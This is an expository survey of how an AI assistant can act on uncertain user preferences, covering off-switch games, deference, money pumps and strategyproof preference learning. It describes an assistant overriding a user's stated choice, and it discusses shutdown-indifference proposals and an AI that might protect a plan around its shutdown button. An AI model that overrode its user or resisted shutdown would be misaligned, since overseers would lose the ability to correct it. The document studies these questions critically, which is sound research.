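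Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates the value of asking with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant could book an expensive hotel for Alice, and it estimates that the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her. Booking it outright is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. The extra 8 comes from the 40 per cent chance of avoiding a bad booking, which would be worth −20 to her on average.

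The result depends on Alice's verdict being connected to U. If she approved 60 per cent of all proposals at random, asking would be worth only 6, and the assistant should book without asking.

### What is one question worth?

In the four-option example, A has the highest average utility, about 0.63. Suppose one of the three candidates is true, all three are equally probable, and the assistant asks which of A, B and C the person wants. If she answers correctly, she gets an option worth 1. Asking is therefore better than booking A if the question itself lowers her utility by less than about 0.37. That would be a large loss for a question, almost as much as the difference between S and the worst option under each candidate.

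Now suppose she sometimes makes a mistake and names one of the other two at random. A wrong answer gets her 0.35 on average under u1, 0.25 under u2 and 0.45 under u3, or 0.35 overall. If she makes a mistake with probability e and asking costs c, then asking and doing what she says is worth

1 − 0.65e − c

If the penalty for asking is 0.1, asking her is better than booking A as long as she is wrong less than about 41 per cent of the time.

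The assistant still needs a common scale for the three candidates to calculate these figures, but only to decide whether to ask. Once she has answered, it can book what she named without comparing utilities across candidates. No rule in the earlier sections breaks the tie between A, B and C with so few assumptions.

### Asking and then ignoring the answer

The case for asking is weaker when the assistant is already confident. Neth changes the example so that the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking it outright is then worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, whichever hotel she really prefers, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than booking outright once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. An error rate that high seems quite likely, since Alice might mishear the question, say what she thinks she ought to want, or deceive herself.

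According to a well-known theorem, free information never makes an expected utility maximiser worse off on average. Neth points out that this doesn't guarantee deference, because the theorem assumes that the assistant can still ignore what it learns, whereas deferring means doing what she says. With a 2 per cent chance of a misleading answer, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Listening and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever she said.

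The same thing can happen in the four-option example. If she names C, booking C is worth 1 − 0.75e on average, and booking A is worth 0.9 − 0.4e, so A is better once her error rate e exceeds about 29 per cent. If she is wrong a third of the time and asking lowers utility by 0.1, an assistant that maximises expected utility will ask her, hear "C", and book A. This is a reasonable bet, since A is nearly as good as C under u3 and is the best option under u1. But hardly anyone would keep using an assistant that did this, and if the choice is hers to make, a higher expected utility doesn't justify overriding her answer.

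There are people whose answers an assistant should overrule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also give a formula for the incentive to defer to someone who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive is

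Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she approves an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and her approval depends closely on U. The second term is the value that would be lost if she made her corrections at random.

Neth's main objection is that this makes deference depend on the robot's initial beliefs. The game was supposed to spare designers the impossible job of specifying what people want, but specifying the right initial beliefs about that is presumably just as hard. A robot with strange beliefs will explain away a person's objections as mistakes. This matters little for hotels but a great deal in another of Russell's examples, where a robot is considering a plan that would stop climate change but turn the sky orange for ever.

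Cautious assistants may also avoid asking. Neth notes that decision rules that give special weight to the worst case can lead an agent to refuse free information, because the information might mislead it. Suppose an assistant uses maximin and counts a wrong answer as one of the possible cases. If it asks and does what she says, the worst case is 0, whereas S guarantees 0.4, so it would book S without asking, however rare her mistakes were.

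### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has some code that will delete files from a woman's computer. She knows her operating system's version, but not whether the code is old or new. The assistant knows whether the code is old or new, but not which version she has. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

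| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, she gives the same answers, but the average rises to 1.75 because old code now runs on version 1.0 too. No other strategy gives the two of them a higher average. So an assistant may do better by not always asking, even when the person is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

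Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make all the decisions. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information or the assistant less can, counterintuitively, make it optimal for the assistant to defer less often. These results assume that asking carries no penalty, that there is only one round, and that the person is rational.

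They also show that if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, she can safely make every decision. Sharing that information is usually easy when the tie is between hotels. For example, an assistant that knows about building works next to hotel B should mention them when it asks her to choose.

### People who can't choose between the options

So far we have assumed that the person has a true answer, even if she sometimes gets it wrong. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers someone with two utility functions and no fixed way of trading one off against the other. If an assistant makes her choose between two options she can't compare, she has to weigh the two functions, and the weights vary a little each time.

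Of the two hotels described earlier, X is quiet and expensive, and Y is cheap and noisy. If her weight on quietness varies around a half, she will choose X about half the time and Y the rest. Each choice follows from things she cares about, but to a system that assumes she has one utility function, she appears to make many mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues show that this apparent noise is largest where her two utility functions favor different options. Those are also the choices the assistant has most reason to ask her about.

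Suppose a system models a person as error-prone and has a single best estimate of her utility function, with no measure of how uncertain that estimate is. It will rate one option as definitely better and predict that she will sometimes choose the other, so it never gains by asking her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a system that models a person as error-prone has a reason to defer to her only if it also represents its own uncertainty about what she wants. They simulated 1,000 cases in which a system learned from 30 noisy comparisons. The version with only a point estimate never deferred, while three versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Uncertainty isn't sufficient, because an uncertain system can still estimate that she is less reliable than its own guess.

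Their remedy is to let her say that she can't compare two options. The system then learns several utility functions instead of one. They prove that if she is rational, deferring is never dominated, meaning that neither acting nor doing nothing is better under all her utility functions. This guarantee is weak, because if u1, u2 and u3 all belong to the same person and S is already booked, switching to A isn't dominated either. Their model also assumes that she keeps the current option unless the new one is better by all her utility functions. Asking her would therefore only confirm the booking of S, because she would refuse A, B and C in turn.

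Benavoli and colleagues also find that she generally can't gain by lying to the assistant, because it is trying to maximise her utility and a false report makes it worse at this. They note one exception, in a single decision with random noise. If she knows that a passing error of judgement will make her pick the worse option, then by that judgement she does best to mislead the assistant into picking it too. They expect the exception to disappear when the two interact repeatedly, but leave the proof for later. The result covers one person and one assistant that serves only her and maximises her expected utility. Under some of the other rules, she may be able to get a better booking by misreporting.

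### Indifference and conflict

A person may be unable to choose because she is conflicted or because she is indifferent, a distinction Flanigan and Si (2026) draw in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. Someone choosing between saving her mother and saving a thousand strangers has strong reasons on both sides, while someone choosing between saving an old sandwich and saving a plastic bag has no reason to care. If both must pick one, the records of their choices may look the same.

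An assistant should ask a person who is torn between two hotels, because the choice matters to her, but it can book either one without asking if she is indifferent. It should not toss a coin for her when she is torn. A small study in *Indecision Modeling* (2020) found that people's indecision could not be explained as a wish to toss a coin.

Letting people say that they are undecided also saves questions. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, systems needed considerably fewer questions to learn a person's preferences when she could report indecision, even if she didn't say which kind it was. Answering "I can't decide" shows that she is near the point where her choice would switch, whereas a forced answer shows only which option she chose. When the simulated people had to choose and settled their conflicts in ways that didn't match the system's assumptions, the system learned their preferences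 much less accurately by some measures and only slightly less accurately by others.

The assistant could save even more questions if it could predict when she would be undecided. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested this with choices between two patients who need the same kidney. When people could choose to toss a coin, they often did, but language models from 2024 and 2025 rarely did. Changing the option to "I need more information" made little difference. Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The trained models expressed indecision often, but in over 60 per cent of those cases the person had made a choice. They also missed over three quarters of the cases where the person was undecided. A model can evidently learn how often people are undecided without learning in which cases, though newer models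 may do better.

### Which question should the assistant ask?

Questions take time, so researchers have developed ways to choose the most useful ones. Some systems ask about whatever they are most uncertain about. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes this approach to avoid burdening people unnecessarily. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) explains that other systems ask the question with the highest expected value of information, meaning how much the answer is expected to improve the decision.

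The two approaches can disagree. Suppose again that one of the three candidates is true, all are equally probable, and she answers correctly.

| Question | Candidates separated | Expected utility after the answer | Gain over booking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | u2 from u1 and u3 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| B or C? | u3 from u1 and u2 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| C or A? | u1 from u2 and u3 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Which of A, B and C? | all three | 1.00 | 0.37 |

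In each of the first three questions, one answer has a probability of two thirds and the other one third, so the assistant is equally uncertain about all three. But "A or B?" is much more useful than "C or A?". If she answers "A or B?" with A, either u1 or u3 is true, and A is worth at least 0.9 under both. If she answers "C or A?" with C, either u2 or u3 is true, and the best booking, C, might be worth only 0.5. Regan and Boutilier's regret method needed fewer questions for a similar reason.

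In practice, the simpler approach may be good enough. According to *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, one experiment comparing rules of thumb found that those based on uncertainty tended to work best.

For the cycle, though, asking her to choose from all three options has another advantage, because it is the only question she hasn't already answered.

It also matters whom the assistant asks, and when. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) describes a method for choosing which of several people to ask when they differ in how reliable they are and how much it costs to ask them. The method estimates their reliability as it goes. An assistant with only one user could treat her as several people, since she may answer more carefully on a Sunday evening than during a meeting.

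### Asking about the rule instead of the options

Sometimes the assistant would learn more by asking a person why she makes her choices. The adviser whose favourite meeting place changed with the day could explain all her choices by saying that she goes to the nearest place. Asking her to choose between the library and the coffee shop another thirty times would only repeat the cycle.

Flanigan and Si give a general reason for asking about such priorities directly. Some priorities apply to a series of decisions and don't show up in any single one. Suppose a traveller likes to split her stays among three hotels run by friends. Which hotel she wants tonight depends on where she has stayed recently, and her choices between pairs may well form a cycle. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single outcomes can't reveal that some priorities of this kind exist, even to a learner who knows that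 people may have them. They suggest first asking people to state their priorities, then using these to interpret the comparisons.

The assistant could also ask how she wants it to resolve conflicts. Without explaining maximin, it could ask whether she would rather be sure of a decent hotel or have a good chance of an excellent one and some risk of a bad one. In the four-option example, the first answer supports S and the second supports A. She can answer this even if she can't rank A, B and C, and her answer may apply to many later ties.

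There is some evidence that people can answer questions about rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. These included transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which roughly means that adding or removing an option you wouldn't take shouldn't change your choice. If a participant selected a rule, it might later replace her own choice and determine what she was paid. Participants selected the standard rules 85 per cent of the time, and rules designed as their opposites 10 per cent of the time.

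Participants then chose between lotteries, and often broke the rules they had selected. They broke a rule about as often whether or not they had selected it. An assistant can therefore learn something by asking about rules that it can't learn from choices alone. When the researchers pointed out the conflicts, many participants changed their choices to fit the rule, although they could also have dropped the rule or left the conflict alone.

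In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data for each rule separately. People treated violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the finding for the second rule, with smaller effects. Bayle and colleagues suggest that the other rules, several of which involve lotteries within lotteries, may be too complicated for people to notice when they break them.

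This is encouraging for an assistant that has found a cycle. It can show the person her three choices and ask whether she wants to change one, so that she can pick the repair herself. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) used a similar procedure, showing people their inconsistent choices about risk and letting them reconsider. But the evidence for transitivity comes from laboratory lotteries, and some people may decide to keep their cycle. The finding on irrelevant alternatives also gives a reason to doubt the Borda rule, since someone who wants her choices to follow that principle may not want an assistant that switches hotels because a third one has sold out.

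### Is there an answer to find?

The strongest objection to asking is that a person may form her preference only when asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values. If so, her answer may be neither right nor wrong. The calculation of a question's value then no longer applies, because it assumed that one candidate was true and that she usually named the right option.

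Asking may also change what she wants. Neth notes that the theorem about free information assumes that learning does not change her utility function, but a proposal from an assistant could well change it. A system might even steer her towards preferences that are easy to satisfy.

The objection defeats the first reason for asking but not the second. If she has no prior preference among A, B and C, an assistant that books without asking is also inventing one, and she has more right to do that than it does. The objection does show that the assistant should take care over how it asks, since an answer that depends on which hotel it listed first is hardly her decision.

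Giving her time may help. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023), in *Fast then slow*, studied the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than another makes the other more popular. They paid people to choose quickly but let them revise their choice afterwards. The effect first grew and then shrank as people had longer to think. So an assistant shouldn't treat a quick reply as final if the booking can still be changed. For a serious decision, it could ask again in different words the next day, and treat two different answers as a sign that she hasn't decided.

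### Too many questions, and no reply

An assistant that asks about everything is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants increases its incentive to defer but reduces the value it provides, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Their basic result also assumes that asking carries no penalty. Benavoli and colleagues show that with any penalty for sending a message, however small, a system that is certain of a person's preferences never asks, even when she is perfectly rational. They conclude that people who value their supervisory role shouldn't penalise the system for sending messages. That is good advice when mistakes are dangerous, but someone who lets an assistant book her hotels presumably doesn't want to supervise it closely.

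Developers may instead be tempted to have the system exchange more messages with the person. Benavoli and colleagues describe a strategy in which the system proposes whatever she is most likely to approve, rather than whatever would help her most. They call it "corporate" because it generates many messages, which earn more money for companies that charge by use.

A question is worth more if the answer will be useful again. In the four-option example, a question with a penalty of 0.5 isn't worth asking for one booking. If the answer settles two similar bookings, it is worth about 0.73, so the assistant should ask. This is another argument for asking about rules, which apply to more decisions than a choice between three hotels. But the assistant should also expect answers to go out of date, since the people in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study often changed their answers within two weeks.

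Sometimes she won't reply in time. Suppose asking lowers the value of the outcome by 0.1. If the assistant can still book A at the deadline, it should ask when the chance of a reply is above about 27 per cent. If silence means that she ends up with no hotel, worth 0, the chance has to be above about 73 per cent. So the assistant should choose its fallback before it asks, and tell her what it is. Better still, it could first make a booking that she can cancel, and then ask her. That way she keeps the final say and has somewhere to stay if she never sees the message.

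Her silence is only weak evidence that she likes the fallback, because she may be asleep, so the assistant has to choose the fallback by one of the earlier rules. If one candidate is probably her true ranking, the average favours A. If none is, the case for S is stronger. For a serious step that she couldn't undo, such as giving up the lease on her flat, the assistant should normally wait, even if the offer lapses.

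## Consistency over a series of choices

An assistant usually has to make a series of decisions. Prices change, rooms come free, and a website may offer to exchange one hotel for another several times before the trip. A rule that picks a sensible hotel from a single list can still do badly over a series of offers. The usual test is whether following the rule can lead to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone with what she had at the start but less money.

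### The money pump for a cycle

Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000 (A). She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. For the same reason, she prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. She pays the dean $20 each time to exchange A for C, C for B and B for A, and ends up with her original offer and $60 less.

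She could avoid this by looking ahead. She knows that she would pay for the last exchange, so giving up C for B would eventually leave her with A and less money. She therefore takes C and refuses the rest.

But the dean can change the order of his offers. First he offers to leave her with A for good if she pays $20. If she refuses, he will offer her B for free, and if she refuses that, C for free. If she refuses all three offers, she keeps A for free. She knows that she would accept C at the last step, since she prefers it to A. She would therefore accept B at the step before, since she prefers it to C. So the first offer is a choice between A for $20 and B for free, and looking ahead leads her to pay $20 for a contract that she could have kept for nothing.

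An assistant acting for her can avoid this problem, because none of its candidate rankings contains a cycle. The problem can return if the assistant switches between rankings or combines them.

### Drawing a new candidate for each offer

Suppose the assistant has booked A in the four-option example. Before each offer it draws one of the three candidates at random, and it accepts if the exchange is an improvement under that candidate. Each exchange has a fee that lowers utility by 0.05 under every candidate.

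| Exchange | Candidate drawn | Value before | Value after, less the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | u3 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| C for B | u2 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| B for A | u1 | 0.7 | 0.95 |

Each exchange looks like a gain, but the assistant ends with A and is 0.15 poorer, which is worse under all three candidates. Each exchange is an improvement under two of the three candidates, so the chance that the assistant accepts all three in a row is (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent. If the website repeats each offer until the assistant accepts, the assistant is back at A after an average of four and a half offers, and the cycle can then start again.

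Danan (2010), in *Randomization vs. Selection*, shows that the same thing can happen to anyone who always chooses at random between options she can't compare. She can avoid the losses by deliberately selecting one of the options instead. Choosing at random between options she is indifferent about doesn't cause these losses.

The assistant can also draw one utility function and keep it for the whole series. If it draws u1, it stays at A. If it draws u3, it pays once to move to C and stops. If it draws u2, it pays twice and ends with B, which raises utility under u2 from 0 to 0.9. No single utility function can make all three exchanges worthwhile, because the gains and losses around the full cycle add up to zero before fees.

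Keeping the same candidate makes the assistant less flexible. If it draws u1 and keeps it for ten weekends, it books A ten times, and every booking is worth 0 under u2. If it drew again each weekend, the bookings would be worth at least 0.5 on average under every candidate. A reasonable compromise is to draw again for each new trip but keep the same candidate for all exchanges within a trip.

The assistant should also drop its candidate if the person says something that rules it out. The assistant could still lose 0.15 if it ruled out u3 just after moving to C and u2 just after moving to B. But then only u1 would be left, so it couldn't go through the cycle again.

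### Rules that bring the cycle back

Majority voting is worse than the random draw because the assistant's losses don't depend on bad luck. Each of the three exchanges wins by two candidates to one, so the assistant pays every time. The dean's second scheme also works against majority voting, since A with a fee of 0.05 beats B under both u1 and u3.

The Borda rule does the same if the assistant recalculates the scores for each offer. With only two options, each candidate gives its better option one point and the other none, so the Borda rule is a majority vote. Range normalisation gives the two options 1 and 0, whatever the original difference between them, and variance normalisation also makes the difference the same size for every candidate. Averaging the normalised scores under either method is therefore also a majority vote.

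Minimax regret produces a cycle in the opposite direction.

| Pair | Largest shortfalls | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A 1, B 0.9 | B |
| B or C | B 1, C 0.7 | C |
| C or A | C 1, A 0.5 | A |

An assistant using this rule would pay a fee of 0.04 to exchange A for B, then B for C, then C for A. It would refuse the first exchange if the fee were above 0.05.

All these rules lead to more consistent choices if the assistant scores the full list of options once and keeps the scores. A, B and C then tie under the Borda rule, and each has a largest shortfall of 1, so the assistant has no reason to pay to exchange one for another. Averaging also gives a stable order of A, then B, then C, once the scale is fixed.

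Maximin doesn't cycle between single options, because an option's lowest value doesn't depend on what else is available. But it can lead to losses when lotteries are available. As noted earlier, an assistant that holds S will trade it for the best lottery over A, B and C, then prefer S once it sees the result. If it loses 0.05 in value by switching back, it ends up with 0.35 under every candidate, when it could have kept 0.4. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a more elaborate scheme against people who prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, a preference that maximin tends to produce.

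### A plan that every theory ranks worse

The losses so far come from fees, but Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, gives an example without any. Someone follows whichever moral theory she finds most probable. She gives two theories a probability of 50 per cent each and is about to read a new paper that will raise one of them to, say, 60 per cent. She will then have to choose whether to go up or down, and the stakes will depend on what the paper says.

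| The paper supports | Value of going up, theory 1 | Value of going up, theory 2 | Value of going down, both theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Theory 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

She goes up whichever theory the paper supports. If theory 1 is true, there is a 60 per cent chance that the paper will support it, so before she reads it her plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always going down is worth 4. The figures are the same if theory 2 is true, so her plan is worse than an available alternative whichever theory is true. This happens whenever the paper shifts the probabilities by less than 25 percentage points.

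The argument has three premises:

- If we can't compare the sizes of values between theories, then all we know about each choice is that the theories disagree and one is more probable. The only sensible course is to follow the more probable one.
- What she should choose doesn't depend on options that are no longer within reach. So the first premise still applies when the choice is part of a series.
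- She shouldn't follow a plan if another available plan has a higher expected value under every theory she finds at all probable.

The first two premises imply that she should go up both times, which the third rules out. The Borda rule, variance normalisation and range normalisation (which Gustafsson calls maximising expected normalised value) all fail in the same way, because with two options and two theories, each picks the option that the more probable theory ranks higher.

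The stakes here depend on which theory the paper supports, which may seem odd. Gustafsson also gives a longer version in which a separate random event sets the stakes. With the same 60 per cent, following the favourite theory is worth 5.3 under both theories, and always going down is worth 6.

An assistant could face this problem with two candidate rankings in place of the theories and the person's hotel reviews in place of the paper. But the argument works only if one of the rankings is true, since otherwise they have no probabilities for the reviews to change. The circular exchanges are a problem whether or not one is true, because paying three fees to end up with A is worse than just keeping A under every candidate ranking.

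### Three replies

One reply is to choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. Theory 1 ranks the plan of going up only if the paper supports theory 1 highest, and theory 2 ranks the opposite plan highest. Neither theory ranks always going up first. If we apply the Borda rule to the four possible plans, always going down wins because it comes second under both theories.

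Gustafsson objects that a resolute person ignores evidence she receives along the way and gives one moment a special status for no good reason. She also lets her choice depend on options she can no longer reach, which conflicts with the second premise. These objections are weaker for an assistant, because being given a task is a natural time to make a plan, and the plan can include a response to each piece of news. A plan of always going down does take the paper into account, on the grounds that a shift to 60 per cent is too small to justify risking a loss of 3 for a gain of 1.

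That last comparison assumes that a unit of value means the same under both theories, which leads to the second reply, fixing the scale in advance and maximising expected value. Gustafsson points out that this satisfies the second and third premises as long as the scale never changes, even if the choice of scale is arbitrary, so he thinks it might be the best approach available. Doubling u2 still switches the booking from A to B, but either scale protects the assistant against circular exchanges, so we can't use consistency to choose between the scales.

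Someone could also deny that the third premise matters. The plan of going up isn't certain to turn out worse, since if theory 1 is true there is a 60 per cent chance of getting 5 instead of 4. They could also object to using 60 per cent, because the chance of each result was 50 per cent before she assumed either theory was true. Gustafsson replies that calculating with 50 per cent would rule out maximising expected value even when the theories share a scale.

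Another reason to disregard the third premise is that such series of choices may be rare. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats rarity as irrelevant, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which situations she happens to face. A designer has more practical concerns and can reasonably ignore a series of choices that will never come up. But websites do offer repeated exchanges for a fee, and the person pays for the assistant's mistakes.

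### The money pump for a gap

An assistant that prefers one option to another only when all candidate rankings agree has gaps in its preferences instead of cycles. It has no preference between A and B, or between B and A with a fee of 0.05. So it may exchange A for B, and then B for A with the fee, which is worse than A under every candidate ranking. But it doesn't have to make both exchanges, since it could keep A or stop at B.

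*Money-Pump Arguments* tries to close this escape with four offers in a row. Refusing all of them leaves the assistant with A for free.

1. A for a small fee
2. A for a larger fee
3. B for free
4. B for a small fee

The scheme relies on a principle of precaution, under which the assistant should not go on to a later choice if it might end up with something worse than it can have now and could not end up with anything better. At the fourth offer, the assistant might take either A or B with a fee. Neither is better than free B, and one is worse, so it should accept free B at the third offer. At the second offer, it might then either take A with the larger fee or wait for B. Neither is better than A with the small fee, and one is worse, so it should accept the first offer, paying the small fee to keep A.

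The principle of precaution is the weak point, because an assistant that can rely on itself to refuse all four offers has nothing to guard against.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a policy that makes this possible. Under it, the assistant never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After turning down free B, it can't accept B with a fee, so it keeps A. In the simpler case, after giving up A for B, it can't take A with a fee. The policy would leave the assistant without an acceptable choice only if every remaining option were worse than something it had refused, and an assistant that looks ahead wouldn't have let that happen.

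*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns this idea into a formal rule. It builds on *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015), which proposes eliminating every option that is worse than another, and then every option exactly as good as an eliminated one. Petersen's rule applies this to whole plans, and uses plans the agent could have followed earlier to choose between those that remain. He proves that an agent using the rule never carries out a plan when a better one was available, even if chance affects the results.

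The proof requires that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The preferences shared by all candidate rankings always meet this condition, even though the person's own preferences do not. The rule also never requires the agent to choose something it likes less than another available option. If B sells out and the only options left are A with a fee and no hotel, the assistant can still take A.

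*Money-Pump Arguments* objects to making the policy a requirement of rationality. It argues that an option turned down earlier is a sunk cost once it has gone, so ignoring it can't be irrational. But a designer only needs the policy to be permissible, and the book accepts that someone who merely follows a plan does nothing wrong if she has no preference against it.

### Do the gaps survive?

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that a system with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them. Their example is two friends who share a pizza and exchange it for another only if both agree. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. John refuses to trade mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to trade anchovy for pepperoni. If they start with mushroom and these are the only trades offered,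 they keep it, although both prefer pepperoni.

They could sign a contract in which each gives up one refusal. To make it fair, they let chance decide whether each promise takes effect, and set the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before. The only overall change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which suits them both. They now act as if they had one complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with such gaps will tend to complete their preferences. They acknowledge that the argument is informal, that the friends need similar expectations about future offers, and that the friends look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

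Suppose an assistant has A and knows that if it moves to B, it can then move to A with free breakfast. An assistant that moves only when all candidate rankings agree will refuse B and miss the breakfast. Under Petersen's rule, it moves to B and then either stays or takes A with breakfast, without deciding whether A is better than B. An assistant that doesn't know about the second offer may miss it, but so may an assistant with complete preferences.

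In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that the rule only moves the problem to the start, because the agent picks one plan among several and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences. Petersen compares this to a mule that can't choose between hay and water. Once it starts walking, we can predict where it will go, but it could equally have gone the other way, and next time it might. He also proves that when unforeseen options appear, some gaps in the agent's preferences may close in practice, but never all of them if the agent started with several groups of options that it couldn't compare with each other.

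The disagreement matters most for Thornley's intended use, an AI system with no preference about when people shut it down. Wentworth worries that such a system would pick a plan in which someone does or doesn't press the shutdown button, and then protect that plan. The disagreement matters much less when an assistant books hotels. If the assistant draws one candidate ranking and keeps it for the trip, it deliberately completes the person's preferences. This does no harm as long as the assistant doesn't mistake the result for something the person has told it.

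### Which rules stay consistent?

A person whose preferences form a cycle can lose money through her own choices. The table shows when an assistant acting for her would also lose money by following its own rule, even though each ranking it considers is consistent.

| Rule | Does the assistant pay to go in a circle? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Single closest ranking | No, unless new data change the ranking | Keep one ranking for each trip |
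| New random candidate for each offer | Often | Draw once for each trip |
| Acting only where all candidates agree | It may, but nothing forces it to | Refuse anything worse than an option already turned down |
| Majority vote on each offer | Yes | Count the votes over the full list once |
| Borda rule or normalised average, recalculated for each offer | Yes | Keep the scores from the full list |
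| Average on a fixed scale | No | None needed |
| Maximin | Only if it can use lotteries | Accept the result of the draw |
| Minimax regret, recalculated for each offer | Yes, if the fees are small | Measure shortfalls against the full list |
| Asking before each exchange | Yes, if the person agrees each time | Ask once about all the options |

Most of the remedies are easy to build, and passing the test is a modest achievement. If an assistant used u2 for every booking, its choices would never form a cycle, even if u2 were completely wrong about the person.

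Asking her about each exchange is a special case because the inconsistency in the choices is her own. If she approves each one, an assistant that follows her answers will move her from A to C to B and back to A, and she will have paid three fees. The assistant can prevent this without overruling her by pointing out, before the last exchange, that she is about to pay for the hotel she started with, and asking whether she wants that.

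## Which rules can be manipulated, and by whom

A website that sells someone three exchanges in a row profits from an inconsistent rule, whichever hotel she ends up in. Other people want the assistant to make a particular booking. The owner of hotel B gains if the assistant books B, and so may a friend who is coming along or the company that runs the assistant. They can influence the booking in four ways:

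- People who supply the data can report preferences they don't have.
- Sellers and websites can add options to the list or hide them.
- Developers can add or remove candidate rankings.
- The assistant itself can change what the person wants.

### Lying about preferences

Candidate rankings are descriptions of what someone might want, not voters with a stake in the outcome. Theorems about dishonest voters therefore matter only when people choose what to report, either because several people supply the data or because one person tries to manipulate the rule.

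The person herself can easily manipulate any of the rules. Suppose the assistant uses maximin and would book S, but she would rather take a risk. If she reports that she prefers A to C, her three choices fit the ranking ABC perfectly, u1 is the only candidate left, and the assistant books A. She could get B by reporting B over A, or C by reporting C over B. This harms nobody, because she has only chosen the repair herself. The same would not be true if someone else were using her account.

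Now suppose u1, u2 and u3 belong to three friends who share the assistant and the hotel. Each friend rates the hotels from 0 to 1, and the assistant breaks ties at random.

| Rule | Honest result | The lie | New result | Value to the liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | A, B and C tie | The third friend ranks A above C | A | 0.63 before, 0.9 after |
| Average | A | The second friend rates C at 1 instead of 0.5 | C | 0 before, 0.5 after |
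| Maximin | S | The first friend rates S at 0 instead of 0.4 | All four tie | 0.4 before, 0.53 after |

In the first two lies, a friend whose favourite may lose gives extra support to an acceptable second choice. The third lie works because a single low rating is enough to make an option lose under maximin.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever do better by lying. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, since a vote for the option you like less can only help it win. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers three or more options. If voters may have any ranking and any option can win, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance is a dictatorship, where the same voter's favourite always wins.

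Allan Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance. If such a rule is strategyproof and always picks an option that everyone ranks first when there is one, it must be a random dictatorship, which draws one voter, with probabilities fixed in advance, and picks that voter's favourite. The friends have no reason to lie under this rule, because a friend's report matters only if she is drawn, and then she gets whatever she names.

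An assistant with only one user can let her dictate the choice, although dictatorship is a poor way to run a group. If the assistant books whatever she names, she has no reason to name anything except what she wants.

### Strategyproof learning from human feedback

Developers who train a model on many people's judgements don't have that option. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people who label pairs of answers and care how the trained model behaves. It shows that two existing training methods are not strategyproof. One maximises a cautious estimate of average utility, and the other, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the utility of the worst-off person.

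In the paper's example for the first method, one dishonest labeller disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. In the worst case, this makes the trained model almost worthless to the group, even though a very good model was available.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average utility. Their proof turns each training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A strategyproof method must either follow one fixed labeller, whose wishes may be the opposite of everyone else's, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be nearly worthless.

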